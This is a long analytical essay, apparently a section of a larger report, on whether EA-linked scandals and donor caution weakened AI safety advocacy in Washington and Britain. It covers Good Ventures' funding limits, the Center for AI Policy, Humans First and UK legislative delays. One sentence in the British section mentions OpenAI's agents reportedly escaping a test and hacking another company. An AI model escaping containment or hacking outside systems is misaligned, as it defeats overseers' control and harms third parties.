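The scandals could have reduced AI safety's influence even if no legislator turned an advocate away. If donors stopped funding work that might embarrass them, or advocates kept quiet about what they believed, some proposals would never have reached a legislator. MacAskill criticized this kind of timidity when he complained about a "PR mentality". Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, has described his own caution at length, though he gave several reasons for it besides publicity.

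### How one cautious donor can limit a field

The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025, and about 72% of it came from Coefficient Giving. These figures are best guesses and count some money twice, but no other funder came close. A group that Coefficient turns down has few other places to apply, and smaller donors may take the refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the group. Founders who expect a refusal may never start a group at all. Grantmaking staff who are unsure what their main donor will tolerate may also stop recommending borderline projects, so the donor never hears of them.

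Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports people working on AI safety, says this last problem was serious. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which introduces a podcast interview with him, he believes Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Habryka says that from then on, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, to argue for exceptions. The timing is consistent with a reaction to either scandal. But Good Ventures had stopped funding Habryka's organisation, and the podcast's hosts acknowledged that the interview was one-sided.

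### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It did not publish a list, but readers of *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post that relayed the news, identified wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and "digital minds", meaning research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

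In replies under the post, Moskovitz wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious ("Terminator scenarios"), and that such areas created problems for the "movement/EA brand" as well as for him and Tuna. He later took back part of that reply, saying that readers had misunderstood it, and called "PR risk" too narrow a description of his reasons. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were also scarcer than money. But he also wrote that he could not escape responsibility for the people he funded, "reputationally or otherwise".

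Moskovitz's example of unfair blame involved a 2019 grant from his foundation, not FTX or OpenAI. The group that received it later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Many local people blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although he had not voted for him.

FTX's collapse added to Moskovitz's caution, but mostly because its money disappeared. While Bankman-Fried was giving, Moskovitz felt the movement was gaining more large donors. When FTX failed, he became "quite fixated" on the problem again, since he was once more the one everyone asked for money and blamed for the results. He also thought EA was becoming less attractive to other funders. That could be reputational damage, though he linked it to the growing number of unusual causes he was funding. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called reliance on one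 funder a "structural risk" in *An update from Good Ventures*. He said his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention.

Habryka told Moskovitz that the decision was having a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz accepted this, said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

But the areas he left had little to do with politics. One reader pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk, and Good Ventures was still funding work on AI risk. A donor mainly trying to avoid bad press would have stopped funding AI policy before shrimp welfare.

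### Reluctance to fund the right

Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative groups mattered more politically. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He wrote this two weeks after the 2024 election, in which Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

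Muehlhauser thought this made little practical difference. His team recommended conservative projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. The team had searched for years and found few projects it considered good enough, partly because most people working on AI policy were left of centre. Good Ventures also kept funding work that involved Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships.

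Habryka replied that founders had less reason to work with the political right if the biggest donor would not support them. If so, the donor's reluctance could have caused the shortage of good projects that Muehlhauser described. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, and Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI policy, which weakens his argument in the area most relevant here.

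Others doubted that the reluctance existed. In the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one person replied "This is false" to the claim that Open Philanthropy avoided right-wing projects. Another cited Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union's criminal justice centre and its grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins. But none of these grants concerned AI, and the 2021 grant came before the change that Habryka describes. Muehlhauser's account is better evidence because he worked with Good Ventures and had no reason to invent a restriction that made his own job harder.

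It is less clear that either scandal caused the reluctance. Moskovitz had given heavily to Democrats for years and may simply have disagreed with conservative groups. In the 2024 discussion he mentioned anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work", a fear that any large Democratic donor might have had that year. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. By then the Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, written its AI action plan and renamed the AI Safety Institute. Additional conservative advocates might have had some influence on those decisions, although Trump had promised in 2023 to revoke the order.

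### How much money went to advocacy

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI grew quickly after the scandals. The totals below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
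| Technical safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | Not given |

Technical research accounted for about $111 million of the $183 million increase in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organisation. It also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. However, it does not publish a yearly figure for policy or advocacy, so outsiders cannot tell whether that work grew as fast as the rest.

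The most detailed public estimate comes from Tristan Williams, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy who wanted donors to give more to advocacy. In 2025 Williams was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money paid for direct advocacy, such as lobbying. An unnamed person familiar with the field's funding gave Williams a best guess of 2.5%. That would be $20 million a year if the field spent $800 million, as Williams assumed, or about $14 million using the bulletin's lower total. The estimates are rough because many funders do not disclose political grants.

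Funders also had reasons unrelated to their reputations for preferring research. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published two years before FTX collapsed, emphasised "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether achieving a policy goal would make the world better or worse. Research was safer in this respect, since a wasted grant does little harm, while a badly designed law may last for decades. In 2024 Muehlhauser likewise explained that most of the money went to training people and basic research, instead of campaigns for particular policies, because of uncertainty about AI risk.

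Tax law would keep advocacy's share of funding low even if donors did not fear bad publicity. American groups that mainly lobby are usually organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Donors cannot deduct gifts to these groups, and many foundations and workplace giving schemes cannot support them. A charity that funds too much lobbying can lose its tax-exempt status.

### The Center for AI Policy

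Critics of cautious funders cite the closure of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) more than any other case. CAIP started in 2023 with money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Habryka's organisation ran. CAIP said in its launch post that it was short of funds.

CAIP told Congress openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it wrote a model bill to prevent one. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced models and created a small federal office with the power to block a release. With at most ten full-time employees, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years. It said that three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Outsiders cannot check whether the offices accepted the changes because CAIP kept their names confidential.

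The Center for AI Policy had laid off most of its staff by June 2025. It blamed a lack of funding and said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart. Six months would have come to about $900,000, or about a quarter of 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year, so the field could easily have afforded it.

CAIP's defenders thought that funders demanded much more of advocacy groups than of research groups. They said funders feared that clumsy lobbying would turn AI into a partisan issue or use up legislators' patience. Williams made this argument too, but after talking to people who knew the funders, came to believe that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than Williams had first thought. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about its direction were part of why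 two founding members left.

Sceptics added that when every major funder has declined to support a group, those funders probably know something that small donors do not, and have little to gain by saying it in public. One funder had told CAIP of hearing from third parties that the group was not a good use of money. Following the major funders' lead is sensible for a small donor, but it also means that one influential funder's private worry, whether about competence or publicity, can become a general refusal.

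Two facts count against the idea that funders abandoned CAIP out of fear of controversy. First, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the technology investor Jaan Tallinn's money, had supported CAIP more than once but did not rescue it, though the fund gave away about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Second, Open Philanthropy gave Americans for Responsible Innovation large grants for both its lobbying and its charitable work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. That group also campaigns on AI's present harms, so Open Philanthropy may have preferred advocates who sounded less alarming. It may equally have preferred a better-run organisation. Nobody has produced a document in which a funder rejects CAIP because of EA's reputation.

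### Playing down the label

Individuals and companies could protect themselves more easily by denying that they had much to do with EA. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about EA in 2025, she said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme there.

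Many effective altruists found this hard to believe. Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy for years and had recently joined Anthropic. In 2017 she wrote that they were both excited about effective altruism. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had been early investors in Anthropic. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can choose some of the company's directors.

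Critics argued that such evasions damaged the brand further. Anyone can look up the connections, so denying them makes an ordinary fact look like a secret and seems to confirm what hostile journalists suspect. Successful people who drop the label each avoid some embarrassment, but together they leave the public to associate EA with Bankman-Fried. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotes were misleading, but pointed out that it is hard to look good when a journalist is searching for your most damaging remarks.

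The critics also disagreed about whether outsiders cared. One thought almost nobody did except effective altruists and a few people arguing in bad faith. Another replied that many people in the AI industry disliked EA because they blamed it for Altman's firing. If so, Anthropic's leaders had a practical reason to distance themselves from EA, and the OpenAI crisis had helped create that reason.

Dropping the EA label did not make Anthropic politically timid, since it endorsed SB 53 and lobbied much more that year. The change mainly hurt EA, which lost the public support of some of its most successful members.

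Some of the caution was also a response to effective altruists themselves rather than to the press. Moskovitz said he explained fewer of his decisions because the movement's members used each explanation to start another argument. A recruiter for EA organisations said that several candidates had turned down senior jobs because they didn't want people criticising their private lives on the movement's forum.

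### More money, few places to spend it

By 2026 money was no longer the main constraint. The bulletin forecast that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, would direct $350 million to AI safety that year and that the OpenAI Foundation would give $250 million. By its figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to about 56%. Many AI company employees were also about to become rich as their companies went public.

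The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* (2026) that the field was too narrow to use this money well. He counted only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington, most of which followed the same strategy. They had joined unions, child safety groups and populists to defend state laws, and they expected to get a better federal law by waiting. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that would have applied the strongest state rules on frontier models nationwide but overridden many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

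Leicht liked the bill and admits that this biases him. He also thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He worries that other politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with the coalition on other subjects will now keep quiet. He adds that opponents can easily attack a "tightly-knit cluster of effective-altruist-styled funding vehicles" but would struggle to discredit many unconnected groups with different politics. On this view, EA's reputation does more harm when the field is narrow.

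But Leicht blames the narrowness on the few groups with experienced staff, which attract most of the money and so become more dominant, and on a habit of distrusting newcomers who do not share the field's usual views. He does not blame fear of publicity, and attacking a sympathetic Democrat is not timid. Good Ventures' years of reluctance to fund parts of the right probably made the problem worse.

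Leicht thinks new groups cannot fix this quickly because they need time to hire respected people, test their messages and earn trust in Washington. The best political operatives would also insist on making their own tactical decisions, so donors would have to pay for work they could not control. That is difficult for a donor like Moskovitz, who feels answerable for everything his grantees do.

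## Did new messengers and allies help?

Officials who distrust effective altruists might still listen to a former congressman, a Trump supporter or a bereaved parent. AI safety advocates have increasingly relied on such people. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes former effective altruists building political alliances too broad for a movement attached to "a niche ideology". Some recruits came from well outside politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Berkeley event where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips got advice on how to explain that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

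New messengers and allies may still not help. Allies who join for their own reasons may never mention the danger advocates care about most. Opponents may find out who paid for the campaign and treat the messenger as another effective altruist.

### A former congressman and a student activist

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Their public launch statement the next March, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), stressed their experience in Congress and in health technology. ARI discloses its EA-linked funding. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving as a supporter, alongside the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation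 General Support* records one grant of $3 million over two years. ARI takes no money from companies.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the youth group that sponsored both of California's AI safety bills, in 2020, before the scandals. She said in 2023 that most of its money came from Omidyar's philanthropies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports Encode, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile article in the Stanford Review. In July 2026 Encode helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development.

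Encode has also worked in Republican-controlled states. By April 2026, it and the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of SB 53, had hired lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March. Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, days before he introduced a bill that both groups supported. It also commissioned a poll in Utah and texted voters about the results.

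Republicans in all three states introduced bills that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. The groups evidently had access to these legislators, but the timing does not show who approached whom, since few people draft such a bill in days. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from the officials themselves.

### How the ban on state AI laws fell

ARI and Encode had their most visible success in June 2025, while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They helped to organise a letter against the ban from 260 state legislators from all 50 states. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent among the signatories. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the effort. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names the other organisers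 as Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Transparency Coalition and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

EA-linked funding did not stop ARI and Encode from working with 130 Republican legislators. But the legislators were defending their own powers, and they had reason to do that whoever asked them. They also wrote about the democratic debate in their states and the "broad array of laws" at risk, concerns a legislator could share without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

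ARI used the same method a year later against Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This time 203 legislators from 42 states objected (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). The number may have fallen because the new proposal was narrower and would have lasted for less time.

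Unions and parents joined the 2025 campaign too. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people", The Dallas Express reported. Unions get most of their money from members' dues, so opponents would struggle to portray them as fronts for a foundation. Parents whose children had died from online harms also appealed to Congress, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. ARI and Encode joined Common Sense Media and other groups in signing a letter that told senators families relied on state protections.

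These groups may have influenced Marsha Blackburn, the senator who mattered most. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that when she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, campaigners argued that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists. She then abandoned the deal. But she was also hearing from the populist right. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist and host of the *War Room* podcast, was among those who contacted her office in outrage.

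Another conservative activist, Mike Davis, told Bannon's audience to call their senators and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban* gives most of the credit to Republicans like them, who distrusted large technology companies. Some of that distrust dated from social media companies' handling of posts about COVID-19 and elections. Bannon and Davis would probably have fought the ban without ARI's help.

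The allies won this vote without making the advocates' case. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz wrote that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk aloud, though he presumed it mattered in the background. He thought a coalition with unrelated complaints could defeat a bad bill, but passing a good one would require advocates to explain what the bill was really for.

### The superintelligence statement

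The Future of Life Institute asked people outside the AI safety movement to publicly endorse the movement's central warning. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the institute in 2014, and its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

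The signatories were so varied that it was hard to dismiss fear of superintelligence as an EA eccentricity. But a celebrity gives up little by signing a statement, and Congress has not enacted the ban they called for.

The institute's more practical achievement was building a coalition. Its fellow signatories to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a parents' group. According to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan article that cites reporting by The Verge, Tegmark brought Joe Allen, who covered AI for *War Room*, to the January conference in New Orleans where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on the text. The American Federation of Teachers has since become one of the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, according to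 Gage's *The AI factions* (2026).

### Humans First

Humans First was advocates' most ambitious attempt to find a conservative messenger. The fullest account is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, though Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Allen discussed the idea in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. He did not share their fear that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought their warnings could support a mass movement. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the Center lent it money to start.

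Humans First began as a nonpartisan group, with Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, leading its left wing and Amy Kremer leading its right. McCoy argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people who worry about jobs and surveillance may still believe in "Skynet", the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. Kremer had helped organise the Tea Party movement and obtained the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, so her loyalty to Trump was hard to question. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair.

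On 18 May Humans First published a letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon. Unlike the conservatives who fought the ban on state laws, they raised the advocates' own concerns. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they warned that AI could help people design biological weapons and wanted mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models. This was close to the licensing that Congress had declined to enact in 2023. Some signatories were already involved in the subject. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names a member of the Future of Life Institute's staff and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had recommended Kremer to the Center for AI Safety.

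Trump did not do what they asked. He had planned to sign an AI order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives. Kremer's credentials had helped put the demand to Trump in conservative language, but Sacks and the executives could call him directly. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June asked companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release and imposed no licensing.

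Humans First also campaigned for Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's consent before a child could open an account with a chatbot companion. The bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote even after Kremer led a group to his office, as Spitfire News reported. This was a child safety bill backed by the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, so its defeat is weak evidence about the reputation of AI safety.

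As the group grew, it took up causes that its founders might not have chosen. It joined local protests against data centres, and in October it published an "America First" platform calling for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls have long been popular in AI safety circles, but visa restrictions have not been a standard demand.

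### The astroturf charge

Opponents soon called Humans First "astroturf", a campaign run by rich backers that poses as a grassroots movement. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, said that effective altruists had built a "censorship vehicle" and disguised it for conservatives. Sacks promoted the accusation on social media. On the day of the letter to Trump, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" face of an EA project.

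The critics were right about the origins of Humans First. Its founders worked for the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. By the summer of 2026, the group had not repaid its loan from the centre, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the centre money for several years, that Humans First had never taken any from him, and that it was already separate when she joined. "I don't know who he is," she told the Examiner. She also said she had not known what effective altruism was until a few months earlier. She plausibly took no orders from Moskovitz. Her claim that the group was already separate is harder to accept. She was running its right wing when it launched in March, when it still had a left wing and depended on the centre's loan.

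The critics had weaker evidence for their claim that the movement was fake. The Dossier itself conceded that Bannon's scepticism about AI might be genuine. A Transformer reporter found more than 30 people at a Humans First protest against a data centre in New Jersey, despite heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They had their own reasons for coming, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser had not known about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally. Another critic's claim that photographs of protesters were AI-generated was apparently false.

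The charge still seems to have done the group some harm. Transformer found that the criticism appeared mostly on social media and in private conversations in Washington, but judged that it played a significant role in the group's decision to become purely conservative. Kremer said the reason for the decision was practical, because the left and right speak to their supporters differently. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left over the split, and McCoy also left later.

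The change did not satisfy the critics. In July, Schmad (2026) reported in the Fox News article *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. A large protest against a data centre will attract people from the left even when a conservative group organises it, so Kremer could hardly have avoided the accusation.

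### Did the stigma follow the money?

Opponents attacked Humans First harder than ARI or Encode, though all three had financial ties to EA-linked donors. One likely reason is that ARI names its donors, whereas Humans First presented itself as a movement of everyday people and did not mention its founders on its website. It therefore looked deceptive when the centre's role became known. Humans First was also trying to influence Trump's own supporters, whom the AI industry's allies in Washington most needed to keep.

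The attacks on Encode show that a group could attract the same criticism over a liberal donor who had nothing to do with EA. In criticizing the campaign in Republican states, the Examiner complained that Encode and the Secure AI Project had ties to the left. It cited Omidyar's money and the staff's Democratic connections against Encode, and treated the Secure AI Project's links to Moskovitz in much the same way.

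The article also left out that Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, used to run the FTX Future Fund, a much more damaging connection. The Examiner did mention his seven years at Open Philanthropy, which suggests that a Democratic donor's money seemed more useful against him than Bankman-Fried's fraud. FTX still came up in such attacks, though. In October 2026 Wang pointed out that one of the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* had worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received money from the FTX Future Fund.

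The funding did carry a stigma, but most of it came from Moskovitz's support for Democrats rather than from either scandal. Adding conservative donors would partly remedy this. Money from AI companies would help less, because it invites a different suspicion. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that in July, Public First Action, a nonprofit that received $40 million from Anthropic, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives.

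### Too close to the companies

Some people who want stronger limits on AI think effective altruists should not lead the campaign. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to lead the campaign instead. His article appeared in AI Frontiers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

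Williams's complaint has some basis. Effective altruists who invested in Anthropic or work there might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still hesitate to support a law that would stop the company's work. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and some of the people who asked the government in July to slow the industry down had a stake in it.

The criticism also complicates the astroturf charge. The Center for AI Safety launched AI Frontiers, which has published an essay by Hendrycks warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with happy AIs. Utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, is one of EA's main philosophical influences. Conservatives treat the Center as an arm of EA, yet it has given space to some of EA's sharpest critics. Hendrycks may have strategic reasons to distance himself from EA, but the two are less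 united than Schachtel suggests.

### Polls and the missing comparison

Kremer and her allies already had a receptive audience when they started. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Transformer, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

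These polls measure support for a policy or worry about AI. They do not show whether people would support a rule less if they knew that effective altruists had proposed it, or more if they heard about it from Kremer. To find out, researchers could describe the same rule to several randomly chosen groups and change only the named sponsor. If 70% supported the rule when Humans First proposed it and 60% when an EA organisation did, the 10-point difference would be due to the messenger, apart from sampling error.

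An experiment on the general public might still find no effect, because so few Americans know what effective altruism is. Congressional aides would be a better sample, because more of them have heard of it and their reactions affect who gets a meeting. The researchers would also need a version that described Humans First and then revealed the Center for AI Safety's loan, to test whether a new messenger keeps any advantage after opponents have found out who funds it.

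## Did AI safety fare better outside the United States?

If effective altruism's reputation held AI safety back in Washington, advocates should have done better in countries where politicians had never heard of the movement or did not care about it. But comparing countries doesn't rule out American influence, because most leading AI companies are American and the Trump administration pressed other governments to regulate them lightly.

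### How well was EA known abroad?

Britain is a poor comparison because effective altruism began there and British journalists criticised it early. Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" appeared in Politico on 14 September 2023 (*Archives for Laurie Clarke*), seven weeks before the Bletchley summit and a month before Brendan Bordelon's first big article on effective altruist money in Washington.

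The Citizens, a campaign group, soon used Clarke's article in its dossier *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). The dossier also examined the business ties of Matt Clifford, the technology investor helping Sunak prepare the summit. Clifford was on leave from a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. In December, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) complained that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from Moskovitz and the "convicted crypto-fraudster" Bankman-Fried.

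British politicians could therefore have turned against AI safety because of EA, but few seem to have treated the movement as an issue. In September 2026, Forlini described the Trump administration's attacks on EA for promoting AI "doom". That same month in Britain, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, objected to Clifford taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest and did not mention EA. Her distrust of Anthropic evidently did not extend to AI safety, since she also asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company.

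The movement was less prominent in Brussels and hardly figured in politics in Seoul or New Delhi. Britain is best treated as having some exposure to the controversy, and the other three as having little.

### Britain kept building its institute

When Ian Hogarth took over Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023, the responsible department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. Two years later, the institute that grew out of the taskforce had more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart when the government promised another £500 million in November 2026. That money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share is unclear.

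*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Institutes in several other countries and evaluators in the United States use its testing software. The institute also publishes measurements that governments would struggle to get elsewhere. For example, it found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

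The British government also kept giving senior posts to people from organisations with EA roots. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute and became its chief technology officer, had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Ted Cruz wanted the American government to investigate as a foreign agent. She also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons, and Burnham's government made her the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham said he was delighted that she would keep working in government. One appointment cannot show that EA ties never mattered in London, but Leung's gave her regular access to the prime minister.

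However, the institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. Advocates had helped create an institution that lasted, but its most important work depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and the government that could influence them.

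### The missing British bill

In the UK, Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first programme for Parliament, but then repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it to align with the Trump administration. That June, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, decided to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. By December 2026 there was still no government bill.

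The most persistent campaigners for a ban on developing superintelligence were ControlAI, a nonprofit whose backers include Jaan Tallinn. Its web page *Superintelligent AI* calls for the ban and compares the danger to nuclear war. ControlAI spoke openly about its fear of extinction instead of emphasizing more familiar concerns, and it still recruited mainstream politicians. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament signed a letter on 11 September asking Burnham to support a ban. They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

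The ban was in a bill that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced three days earlier under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech for a new law. Such bills almost never pass without the government's help, and the government said Sobel's was not the right approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban that month, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the campaigns in both countries to a growing fear of losing control. The British campaign had wider support across parties, but an MP risks little by signing a letter, and neither government wanted a ban.

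British ministers gave several reasons for not legislating, and none concerned the AI safety movement itself. In late September, a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

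This was a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. And models built abroad can still harm people in Britain. Narayan (2026) was less definite in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, writing that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

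Two parliamentary committees disagreed with the government that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators could not test systems before release or block dangerous ones. But the full findings, in its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrate on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. AI safety advocates gained a useful ally for legislation, though the committee had reached its view mostly for its own reasons.

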